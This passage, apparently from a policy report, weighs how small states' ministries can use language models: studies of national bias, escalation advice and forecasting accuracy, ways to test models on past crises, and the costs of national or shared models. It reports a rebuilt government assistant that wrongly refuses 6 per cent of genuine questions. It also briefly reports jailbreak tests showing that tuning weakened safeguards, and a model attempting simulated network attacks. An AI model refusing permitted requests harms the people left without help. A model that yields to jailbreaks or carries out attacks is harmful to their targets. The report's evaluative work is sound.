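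The voting test gives the firmest evidence because its results can be compared with real votes. Four models voted as each permanent member on 66 draft resolutions that the Security Council had rejected. Choi and colleagues added a point when a model voted "yes" where the country had voted "no", added half a point when its vote was one step too favourable, and subtracted points for errors in the other direction. All four models made the United States look more agreeable than its record, with scores from +16 to +24.5. GPT-4o mini gave China and Russia −30 each, but the other three models scored China slightly above zero.

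Other results are harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues told each model that a resolution had been vetoed, when it had actually passed, and asked which country was responsible. The Mistral model named Russia in 584 of about 650 cases. The researchers count this as bias, but Russia has cast more vetoes than any other country, so it is a sensible guess for a model given a false premise. GPT-4o mini named the United States most often. For the tests that ask for opinions, the researchers built a reference ranking from voting records, which puts China first for maintaining peace and security. Many diplomats would dispute that ranking, so a model that departs from it isn't necessarily wrong.

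The results most useful to small states are in an appendix on ten elected members, including Malta, Gabon, Mozambique and Ghana. The models did not favour one bloc over another on these states' votes, but they predicted too much support for the drafts. GPT-4o mini scored +4.33 on 19 Ghanaian votes. Ghana never voted against any of these drafts, so the score could rise only when the model predicted a "yes" where Ghana had abstained, which added half a point. The model must have done this on nearly nine of the 19 votes. Small states often abstain to avoid choosing between larger powers, and a foreign ministry that relied on such a model to count votes would overestimate its support.

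These results are more compatible with Chupilkin's than they appear. A model can endorse a right to food that Washington rejects and still describe Washington as a cooperative member of the Council, because it draws on different kinds of text to answer the two questions. Chupilkin also tested different models.

### The same sentence with another country's name

The largest audit, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), compares how 16 open-weight models treat nearly all countries, including small ones. It uses 1.9 billion data points in English, Russian and Chinese. The researchers wrote sentences that contain enough information to answer a question, then swapped the names, so any change in a model's answer must come from the name. For example, if a country's funding claims collapsed when its partners asked for proof, the right label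 is "not credible", whether the country is Sweden or Algeria.

Each country's score showed how far its results were above or below the average for the same sentence, in standard deviations. Western industrialised countries averaged +0.28 and countries of the Global South −0.05. Sweden scored highest, at +0.62, and North Korea lowest, at −1.26. The richest countries did well and the poorest badly on all four tasks, which covered sentiment, diplomatic credibility, breaches of international law and resilience in humanitarian crises. The gap was widest for resilience, which donors and relief agencies regularly judge in poor countries.

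The pattern resembles the tendency of credit rating agencies to favour countries that feel familiar. Asking in Chinese or Russian more than halved the size of the effects but did not change their direction. Larger models showed stronger effects than smaller ones, and Qwen3 showed slightly stronger effects than the previous version of the same size, so a ministry shouldn't assume that an upgrade will reduce them.

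The scores measure each country against the spread of answers to the same sentence, so a tiny difference would produce a large score if all the answers were nearly identical. They do not show how often a model gave a wrong label. The test also used single sentences, whereas a ministry normally gives a model several pages of evidence. That evidence might outweigh the effect of a name, though Elbouanani and colleagues did not test this.

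Their results also conflict with Bladon and Bent's on the role of tuning. They found the same preferences in untuned models, and tuning weakened those preferences. The most likely reason is that classifying a sentence and taking sides in a dispute are different tasks. Few ministries need to settle the question, because they can test only the finished model they plan to use.

### Advice on using force

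*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, tests what language models recommend in a crisis. The researchers wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, varied the countries to produce 66,473 questions, and put these to seven models. In one scenario, a government has declared a border treaty void and wants the territory for its resources. It can accept the border or send in troops to force a negotiation.

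Three of the models, Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller version of Llama 3.1, recommended force to the United States and Britain in more than half of the two-option scenarios. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were much less inclined to escalate. Differences between models probably mattered more than their countries of origin, since the smaller Llama chose force far more often than a larger version from the same company. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) later added DeepSeek V3, which was among the models more inclined to escalate.

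The models' advice depended on which options they were given. When Jensen and colleagues added a threat of force as a middle choice, Gemini picked it most of the time, whichever country it was advising. All the models chose large-scale intervention less often once a smaller one was available. Language models seem to favor the middle option, as ministers do when civil servants give them three.

The test has no correct answers, so it measures the models' inclinations, not their errors. The models might have recommended force more often to the United States because of its military power, although the results barely changed when the researchers kept only scenarios common to all five great powers. The reported results include little about small states. Where a scenario could apply to any country, the researchers used the 40 biggest military spenders, and they published detailed results only for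 the United States, Britain, China, India and Russia. They also tested only in English.

In a follow-up study of nuclear decisions, DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10 per cent of crisis scenarios, the most of seven American and Chinese models, according to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. Officials in a small state without such weapons might ask a model how a nuclear-armed neighbour will behave, and could get an alarming answer that reflects the model's tendencies more than the neighbour's likely behaviour.

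### Accuracy on poorer and less reported countries

A model's bias towards one country matters less if the model is badly wrong about both. Nemkova asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to forecast whether deaths from conflict in a country would rise by more than 30 per cent over the next 30 days. The test covered 660 country-months, including 132 real escalations. For the seven least reported countries, among them Somalia, Yemen and South Sudan, Llama predicted an escalation every time. For the four most heavily reported, GPT-4o never predicted one, so it missed all five that occurred.

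Nemkova scored the forecasts with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of escalations caught. The seven least reported countries had 53 escalations in 210 months. Raising an alarm every month would catch all 53 but be right only a quarter of the time, for a score of 0.40. Llama did this and scored 0.40, so a disaster office would have learned nothing from its forecasts. Over all 22 countries, Llama scored 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.33, while a simple statistical formula scored 0.40. The formula used eleven facts about the previous month, such as the number of deaths and whether it was rising, but not which country it was.

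That comparison is a little unfair, because the models had only the country's name and the dates. But when Nemkova gave them three months of event counts, their overall scores fell to 0.25 and 0.17. Somalia's government would therefore have done better using a spreadsheet and its own casualty records than using either model.

How officials phrase a question can affect a model's accuracy as much as the information it has. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), GPT-4 labelled the coming month in Somalia as escalating, calming, stable or peaceful, and was right only 17 per cent of the time. It also estimated the number of deaths, and the labels that followed from those estimates were right 83 per cent of the time. Extra documents roughly halved the error in its estimates of deaths for Israel and Iran, made no difference for Ethiopia and slightly increased the error for Somalia.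 In this test, the documents did not help most where the model started with the least information.

The gap is smaller for ordinary facts. Eight of nine models in *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a set of geographical questions, answered more accurately about high-income regions than low-income ones, by at most 5.8 percentage points. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots averaged 91 per cent on current news about the United States and Canada, 89 per cent on African news and 79 per cent in Hindi. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 90 per cent in Hindi, so better models seem to be closing this gap. But Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, and most small languages have far less text for models to learn from.

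For languages with little training text, asking in English may be safer. *BRoverbs* (2025) cites an earlier test in which models often answered more reliably in English than in these languages, although they did better in the native language when it was well supported. A Malawian official could ask a question in both English and Chichewa and look for disagreements, which are easy to find and a good sign that someone should check a document.

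Language models check claims much more accurately when they have the right document. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that models judged claims from richer regions more accurately than claims from poorer ones, but were over 98 per cent accurate when they had the correct document. Poorer countries, however, have fewer such documents. In *MultiGlobeQA*, all nine models did better on high-income regions even when they were given the facts they needed. The facts for those regions were typically 1.4 times as long as those for other regions.

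Local training data can help too. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, had models sort descriptions of events in Nigeria and Cameroon into categories such as battles, riots and attacks on civilians. Four small general models were right 62 to 79 per cent of the time. Two models the researchers had tuned on 81,104 African events were right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. Adding a loaded phrase to a description changed the general models' choice of category in up to two-thirds of Cameroonian cases, so anyone who writes the reports could influence the count in each category.

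The tuned models were resistant to loaded phrases, but they were still markedly more likely to treat violence by the state in Nigeria as legitimate than violence by other groups. A government that tunes a model on its own records might not object to this bias, so there is reason for someone outside the security services to check the results.

### From the tests to real staff work

A ministry can predict little about a model's answers from its country of origin. Bladon and Bent found that nationality partly predicted which way tuning moved a model, but three of the four Chinese models ended near neutral or slightly against China. In Chupilkin's study, American models were far from Washington's positions, and the Chinese model was the closest of the four to them. A government that buys from a friendly country in the hope of friendly advice, or avoids a supplier only because it expects propaganda,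 is relying on a weak signal. Nationality is much more useful for judging who could withdraw the model.

The tests also differ from staff work in how the models were prompted. Chupilkin's models had no assigned role and gave one-word answers, while an official would write "you are advising the foreign ministry of Malta", attach last year's policy paper and ask for two pages. Any of these differences could change the result. Chupilkin lists assigned roles, other languages and repeated questions among the things that still need testing. Choi and colleagues did assign roles, and their models still misjudged how countries vote, which suggests that a role alone won't fix the problem.

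Developers have also replaced nearly all of the models in these studies, so current models may not favor nuclear threats as strongly as DeepSeek did, or UN resolutions as strongly as GPT-5 did. The news test shows that newer models are generally more accurate, but the audit found no sign that they are less biased. The studies' numbers will soon be out of date, but a ministry can reuse the methods.

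### Whether officials follow the advice

Biased advice does less harm if the people who receive it correct it. Muki and Owolabi warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when local reports contradict it, but the evidence for this among officials is weaker than they suggest. One study they cite, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023, consisted of three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, they were more likely to follow either kind of advice when it matched a stereotype.

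The second result may be more worrying for foreign policy. If officials already distrust a neighbour, they are likely to accept an assessment that it is preparing an attack and to question one that it is not. The civil servants did not show this effect, but they took part soon after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm used to detect benefit fraud, which had probably made them wary.

None of these experiments used a language model, and none tested a small team with a few hours to decide. A prediction is also easier to resist than a summary, because an official can compare a forecast of conflict with reports from the border, but can't know what was in the 48 reports a summary left out without reading them. When officials rely on summaries, requiring someone to read a sample of the original reports would probably help more than training officials to be sceptical.

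### Testing a model on past crises

CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends that governments routinely test models before using them. A ministry can build a better test of its own needs than any think tank, because it has files on its own past crises. It could start with about 30 cases, such as floods, border incidents, price shocks and threatened credit downgrades. Half should be false alarms, because otherwise a model that always predicts disaster would score well. For each case, an official collects only the information the ministry had on the day of the decision, and separately records what happened afterwards, preferably from later measurements.

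The hardest part of testing a model on a past crisis is making sure that its training data did not include the outcome. If Malawi gave a model its files from April 2016 and asked how many people would need food, the model might repeat the figure of 6.5 million, which newspapers published around the world. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to "pretend not to know" an outcome does not reliably stop it from using what it learned in training. A ministry can first ask the model about the event without the file, and drop the case if the model gives the correct result. Crises that happened after the model's training ended are the best test cases. Small states have an advantage in finding cases because the foreign press probably never reported many of their local floods and border quarrels.

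The ministry should test the model with the prompt, language and role that its staff would use, and compare the model's forecasts with those of a simple rule such as "next month will be like this month". If the rule does as well, the model adds nothing to the forecast, although it may still save time in writing it up. Thirty cases are enough to expose a bad model but not to choose between two good ones, because a model that is right 80 per cent of the time would usually get anywhere from 20 to 28 of them right, depending on luck.

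Tests for bias are easier, because they need no record of what happened. An official can take the same 30 files, replace the neighbour's name with another country's, and see whether the assessment changes. With ten names, this gives 300 answers, and any consistent difference comes from the name, as in the audit of 16 models. The official has to leave out names that make a file absurd, such as a landlocked country's name in a file that describes the neighbour's navy. Reversing the order of the options, or removing the middle one, shows how much the advice depends on how the ministry asked.

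A foreign ministry could run a similar test on its own UN votes. It could tell the model which country to represent, supply the government's published positions, and ask for a vote on each of the last few hundred resolutions. The overall rate of agreement would mean little, for the same reason that GPT-5's match with Timor-Leste does. It would be more useful to count how many of the country's abstentions and "no" votes the model got right, and to read through the ones it got wrong, some of which the ministry itself may no longer be able to explain.

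The files may be sensitive, and the harm from exposing them to a foreign supplier could outweigh the benefit of the test. The ministry can avoid this by using old cases that the government has already made public, or by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Either way, it should record the exact version it tested and keep the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. When the supplier replaces the model, the ministry can rerun the same 30 files and learn within a day or two whether the new one gives different advice.

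## Building, adapting or sharing a model instead of renting one

A ministry can test a foreign AI model on its own past crises, find it reliable, and still lose access to it overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. Keeping a model under national control would prevent that. A government can rent a frontier model over the internet, run an open-weight model on its own computers, tune such a model on national data, or train a new one, alone or with other countries. Each option gives more control than the one before and usually costs more. For most small governments, running an open-weight model gives most of the protection against losing access, and training a new one adds little.

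In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer governments a framework for this choice. Some of them led the Singaporean and Swiss national models described below, but they do not urge every country to build. They suggest that governments compare the options on control, security, cost, economic benefit, available skills, fit with local language and law, and how fast prices are falling. They also treat the choice as temporary, so a government might rent now and build later, as long as it runs small pilots in the meantime, because skills take years to develop. It should also decide in advance what would make it reconsider, such as a supplier raising its prices.

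### What it costs to run a model

A running model normally needs all its parameters in the fast memory of specialised processors. Engineers often round each parameter to four bits, which saves memory but slightly reduces accuracy. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 35 gigabytes. It fits on one professional graphics card with 48 gigabytes, leaving 13 for the text it is processing.

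Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs 1.4 terabytes of memory when stored at four bits per parameter. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The model uses only 104 billion parameters for each word, because each layer uses 16 of its 896 specialised blocks. This reduces calculation but not memory, since the next word may need a different 16. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, so one large server can hold the model. But its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, recommends at least 64 chips for efficient use (*Kimi K3*, 2026).

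The table gives rough yearly budgets in US dollars, using assumed prices. A 48-gigabyte card costs US$10,000, plus another US$10,000 for servers and spares. Each of the larger chips costs US$50,000, plus US$25,000 for equipment. Electricity costs 30 cents a kilowatt-hour, and an engineer costs US$50,000 a year.

| Yearly cost | 70-billion-parameter model, 10 cards | Kimi K3, 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
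| Hardware, spread over four years | 50,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Electricity | 16,000 | 336,000 |
| Engineers | 150,000 (three) | 300,000 (six) |
| Total | 216,000 | 1,836,000 |

Renting is much cheaper at this scale. Moonshot AI charges US$3 per million tokens sent to Kimi K3 and US$15 per million returned, and a token is about three-quarters of an English word. If 1,000 officials each made ten requests a day on 250 days a year, sending 4,000 tokens and getting 1,000 back each time, the annual bill would be US$67,500. Owning the hardware for Kimi K3 would cost 27 times as much, so it would pay off only for a government with at least some 27,000 such officials.

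The smaller model costs about three times as much as renting a far better one. Most of its cost is salaries, and a small country may find engineers harder to get than GPUs. A finance ministry could still fit the smaller model into an ordinary IT budget, whereas running Kimi K3 would be a national project. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system that also serves operators of critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

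### Portugal's rebuilt assistant

A small model is good enough for some government work. Portugal's government website, gov.pt, has had an AI assistant since January 2025. It uses a large technology company's model to answer questions about more than 2,300 public services. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative they built at the University of Lisbon with the agency responsible for the original.

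The team copied about 2,300 pages from gov.pt and indexed them by paragraph. For each question, search software finds the closest page titles, and the model checks whether the question is about public services. If it is, the software passes the model up to three relevant pages, and the model writes an answer from them. This technique, called retrieval, gives a model facts without retraining it. The main model was Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that the team had tuned on Portuguese text, with its weights rounded to four bits.

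The test had 146 questions, 21 of which the assistant should have declined to answer. Each question also had a wordier version, for 292 in total. Another AI model compared each answer with the correct one and scored the match from 0 to 5.

| System | Short questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with gov.pt pages | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Existing gov.pt assistant | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 |
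| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio 8B with gov.pt pages | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The two assistants scored almost the same. On short questions, access to the government's own pages raised Gervásio's score by 0.61 points, while tuning on Portuguese had added only 0.24. Branco and colleagues did not test the untuned Llama with the pages, so a government might not need the tuned version. The judge was also Llama 3.3, so it may have given higher scores to Gervásio's phrasing because Gervásio is derived from it.

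The rebuilt assistant was too cautious, wrongly rejecting 6 per cent of the genuine questions as outside its subject. After a storm, it could tell one in 17 people asking about emergency housing that it can't help.

Speed under load also matters in a crisis, when many people ask questions at once. In the load test, on ten 48-gigabyte cards, the 70-billion-parameter model wrote 100 tokens within 30 seconds for nearly all of 100 simultaneous users, but took up to 89 seconds with 500 users. The smaller Gervásio served 500 users within 15 seconds, but its answers were much worse. A disaster office could keep both and switch to the small one for simple questions, such as which shelters are open.

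Branco and colleagues say the costs are comfortably within reach of public agencies but give no prices. Even a cheap assistant can be a waste of money if its advice is unreliable. Lu and colleagues mention a legal chatbot that New York City shut down for that reason after spending more than US$600,000 on it. Retrieval is best suited to questions that a government page already answers. For questions that no page answers, such as whether a neighbour is about to close the border, a larger model's general ability probably matters more.

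### Whether a national model knows its country

Governments often want a national model because they expect it to understand the country better. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 spurred Korean efforts to build national models by describing the Dokdo islets as disputed between South Korea and Japan, contrary to Seoul's position. A government may reasonably want its public website to give the official position, but a model that has learned to repeat that position would be poor at predicting how Tokyo will react.

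Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the expectation in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. They gave ten models multiple-choice questions about China, France, Norway, South Korea, Thailand and the United States, in each country's main language. There were 100 to 227 questions per country, from sources such as citizenship tests and school and civil service exams. The table compares the percentage of correct answers for five models with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, using questions about the country closest to each of the five models' homes.

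| Questions about | Home or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2 72B | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| France | Mistral 123B | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX | 71.7 | 87.6 |
| Thailand | Typhoon 8B | 45.8 | 72.7 |
| Norway | Nordic 8B, from Sweden | 61.4 | 95.0 |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o. The Thai and Nordic models are small, so it is fairer to compare them with Llama 3 8B, the model their developers built them from. Llama scored 47.1 on the Thai questions and 62.4 on the Norwegian ones, slightly higher than the local model in each case, so the extra training on local text made no visible difference.

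The Nordic model was more disappointing. AI Sweden, Sweden's national AI centre, built it to serve Nordic languages and cultures, but native speakers rated the cultural fit of its written answers about Norwegian life 1.8 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for the original Llama and 5 for GPT-4o. Only 15 people rated answers across all six languages, and the model might do better in Swedish, but it is hard to see why a Norwegian office would choose it.

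HyperClovaX is a better argument for national models. It was far behind GPT-4o on the Korean questions but 14 points ahead of the next large foreign model. The second comparison matters more to a government worried about withdrawal, because it might lose access to the best foreign model.

Tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. Chae and colleagues made 750 attempts to trick each model into giving harmful answers, on subjects such as crime and self-harm. Llama 3 8B gave them in 15.6 per cent of attempts, and the Thai and Nordic models made from it did so two to three times as often. A government that tunes a model for public use therefore has to retest the model's safeguards. All these models are now old, but a ministry can test a current one on its own civil service exam in a few days.

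### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. They published its training data and code as well as its parameters, so anyone can inspect how they made it. The largest version has 70 billion parameters. Training it took about three months and more than 6 million processor-hours, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026).

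At US$2 an hour, the rate the Chinese company DeepSeek used in a published estimate for one of its own models, the final training run would cost about US$12 million. SwissCommunity's *Switzerland offers the world a Romansh-speaking AI model* reports that the journalist François Pilet, who mocked the model's early errors, put the cost at ten million francs. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a model, including trial runs, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final training run, which would bring the total to between US$14 million and US$48 million before salaries. Switzerland could train the model because it already had Alps, a public supercomputer with about 11,000 Nvidia chips. A country without one would have to rent or buy the computers first.

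Upgrading a model takes less computing than training a new one. The team made version 1.5, released in July 2026, by continuing to train the existing models. This took roughly 2 million processor-hours, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

The clearest example of a government using Apertus is the canton of Ticino, which translates administrative documents with it on processors in its own data centre. The migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. The translation tool previously used a model from the French company Mistral, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. That model's parameters were also public, so the switch improved Ticino's knowledge of the training data more than its protection against being cut off. The Swiss IT company ti&m reports in an interview on its website that the Federal Supreme Court is running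 a pilot.

*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), a Swissinfo review, reports more than 4 million downloads but only about 70 known deployments. An engineer at Artificialy, the firm behind Ticino's tool, thought the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Liip, a Zurich agency that runs an assistant for questions about the city, had not used Apertus for any client because its answers did not follow the sources closely enough. In one test, though, the assistant got Zurich's population wrong partly because the search software had not found the latest figure.

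The Apertus project has given one canton a good private translation tool, trained a group of engineers, and given other countries a model to study. It has not given the Swiss government a substitute for a frontier model, and its makers say they did not try to build one.

### Singapore's SEA-LION

Singapore changed its approach after one attempt at training a model from scratch. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, began SEA-LION in late 2022 to learn how to build models and to serve the languages of Southeast Asia. The first version, released in late 2023, came in two small sizes, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The team trained it from scratch partly because the licence of the best available open model, Meta's first Llama, prohibited commercial use.

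Licences soon improved, so the team built its next versions by continuing to train other developers' models on regional text. The 70-billion-parameter version took about 76,000 processor-hours, or roughly US$150,000 at the same hourly rate, almost 80 times less than Apertus. A 9-billion-parameter version took 1,350 hours, or less than US$3,000. Collecting and checking text in Khmer, Lao and Burmese probably cost far more than the computing. The team also had to write its own tests, because no good ones existed for some of these languages. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a tuned national model costs several million dollars in total, which is consistent with the US$2.5 million that OpenJM spent in Jamaica.

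The team reduced the fourth version to 27 billion parameters after users in the region said larger models were too expensive to run. Small states could save money by asking users what they can afford to run before choosing a model's size.

Neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires its officials to use the national model, and there is little public evidence of how much Singapore's ministries use SEA-LION. SkillsFuture Singapore, a government training agency, analyses about 30,000 customer cases each quarter with a purchased model and its own private database. Officials who can choose will usually pick the better tool. A national model that nobody uses offers little protection in a crisis, because staff will not know its weaknesses.

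The table sums up the four options for a government with 1,000 users. The first two costs come from the invented budgets above.

| Option | Cost | Capability | What survives a cut-off | What stays foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | About US$68,000 a year | The best on sale | The ministry's documents and tests | The model, the computers and the law over them |
| Run a downloaded model | US$0.2 million to US$1.8 million a year | Well behind the best at 70 billion parameters, close to it with Kimi K3 | The downloaded version | Chips, later versions, choices made in training |
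| Tune one | Up to several million dollars, plus running costs | Much like the original, sometimes better in a local language | The tuned version and the data | The same as for running one |
| Train one | US$12 million or more, plus staff and running costs | About two years behind, in the case of Apertus | The model, the data and the skills | Chips and much of the software |

### Sharing the cost

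At a United Nations summit in September 2024, Singapore and Rwanda presented the AI Playbook for Small States, which they had written for the Forum of Small States. Yew and colleagues summarise it as a call for small states to form coalitions that combine their demand and talent rather than try to stand alone. The Playbook offers guidance but no shared fund or computing centre.

Sharing a model would substantially cut the cost of running it, because a group does not need a full team in each country. Suppose six island governments, each with 1,000 users, share a 70-billion-parameter model. Their busiest hours rarely coincide, so they might need only four times the hardware and electricity of one government, and four engineers instead of 18. Together they would spend about US$464,000 a year. Each government's share would be about US$77,000, which is only slightly more than renting, compared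 with US$216,000 for running the model alone.

The islands would first have to agree how to decide whose requests wait if a hurricane hits two of them in one week. The machines should be at two sites far enough apart that one storm cannot hit both, and no member should be able to shut the others out. The European weather centre handles such questions through a formal agreement that gives its members votes, and a shared AI service could do the same on a smaller scale.

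Woodward and Rogoyski call shared computing a workable middle path. They cite EuroHPC, through which European states buy supercomputers together, and a supercomputer in India financed by the United Arab Emirates and powered by American chips. The Indian machine is weak evidence of what Vanuatu or Malawi could arrange, and joint buying of AI services by small states remains mostly a proposal.

So far, countries have shared models less formally. Singapore paid for SEA-LION, and anyone in Laos or Cambodia can download it. AI Singapore built one version on Apertus, so Swiss taxpayers' money also helped produce a model for Southeast Asia. Sharing this way needs no treaty, but Laos has no say in what Singapore's engineers do next. It could gain some influence at little cost by contributing text and test questions in Lao, which the engineers find hard to get.

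### Reliance on American chips

Many critics argue that national AI programmes only replace one form of dependence on the United States with another. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70 per cent of projects had at least one foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners were American. Yew and colleagues compare sellers of "sovereign" AI to the oil companies of the twentieth century, which controlled production in countries that nominally owned the oil.

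Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, conclude that almost no country could control every layer of AI, from minerals to applications, and warn of duplicated or wasted public investment. They work at Brookings and a Brussels think tank, which both receive donations from Google, Meta and Microsoft. But Woodward and Rogoyski, who had no outside funding, reach much the same conclusion.

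The critics are largely right about training. A government that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a data centre to avoid American clouds still depends heavily on the United States if it fills the centre with American chips. The critics are less convincing about running a model, because losing access to new chips takes effect far more slowly than losing access to a service. The June 2026 letter stopped Fable 5 within hours because Anthropic was running it. A letter could not stop a model downloaded to a computer in Bridgetown, and if Washington banned chip sales to Barbados, the chips already there would keep working. SATW's *Compliant by design* notes that Switzerland had already bought its chips when the United States restricted exports.

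The cards would eventually fail, but probably not quickly. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, faults in the chips or their memory caused more than half of the 419 interruptions in 54 days, according to Lu and colleagues. At that rate, ten cards would have about one fault a year, and many faults need only a restart. A government with a few spares would have years, rather than a weekend, to find another supplier.

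Running a model on local machines brings back the physical risks that Bahrain faced with its data centres. A flood, for example, can destroy the ten cards the model runs on. But a ministry can keep a second copy of the model at an embassy, as it can with its land register.

### What Chinese models add

The best downloadable models, which are Chinese, have made this option much more attractive. On GDPval-AA, which compares how well models do professional office work, Kimi K3 scored 1,686 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,747, according to Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3*. A gap of that size would normally mean that judges prefer Fable's work about 59 per cent of the time. Kimi K3 also outscored Claude Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic's customers fell back on in June. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the gap has probably widened.

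The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests by British and American government agencies in which models attacked a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Having to fall back on Kimi K3 would therefore set back a small state's cyber team more than its translators. The model's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks, and criminals can download it too.

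Running a Chinese model on a government's own computers removes some of the risks of using one. South Korea's data protection authority investigated DeepSeek for sending users' data abroad without proper safeguards, but that problem was with the company's own service. A copy on a ministry's machines needs no connection to China. It still contains whatever its developer put into it, including any bias like the one Bladon and Bent found in Qwen, so a foreign ministry should test it with the countries' names swapped. Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, which is a reason not to let it send messages or move money unsupervised.

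Politics may be the larger risk. In July 2026, an association of small technology companies, and then a group including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, defended open models in response to reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. That same week, OpenAI and Anthropic were presenting their views on Chinese models to officials. American limits would not bind a ministry in Fiji, but they could stop American websites from distributing the models and American clouds from running them. The United States could also make access to American models conditional on avoiding Chinese ones.

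The licence for Kimi K3 matters for shared services because a business that sells access to models and has more than US$20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. A ministry or small regional centre should be well below that limit.

### Open-weight models as insurance

A government that rents a frontier model for daily work can protect itself by keeping a downloaded one for emergencies. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, plus an open-weight fallback that the country stores itself and tests regularly.

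The full ten-card service costs US$216,000 a year, about US$148,000 more than renting. If the yearly chance of a cut-off at a bad moment is 2 per cent, the service is worth buying as insurance only if that cut-off would cost the country more than US$7.4 million. A smaller fallback, with one two-card machine and a quarter of an engineer's time, would cost about US$26,000 a year. At the same 2 per cent chance, it would be worth having if a cut-off would cost more than US$1.3 million. It could serve a crisis team of a few dozen people, but not the whole civil service.

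Another fallback, which needs no hardware, is to rent an open-weight model that several providers offer. A ministry can then change providers and keep the same model, so its tests and instructions still apply. On the day Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's parameters, the marketplace OpenRouter offered the model from seven providers, most of them at the same price. Here too, the ministry's providers should be under different governments.

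*Apertus after 8 months* (2026) describes how Liip built its Zurich assistant so that engineers can swap models, which let the company move to Apertus when it came out. A disaster office could practise such a swap by switching off its rented model for one day a year and working with the fallback model. Staff would learn which tasks the fallback does badly and could write down how to do them by hand.
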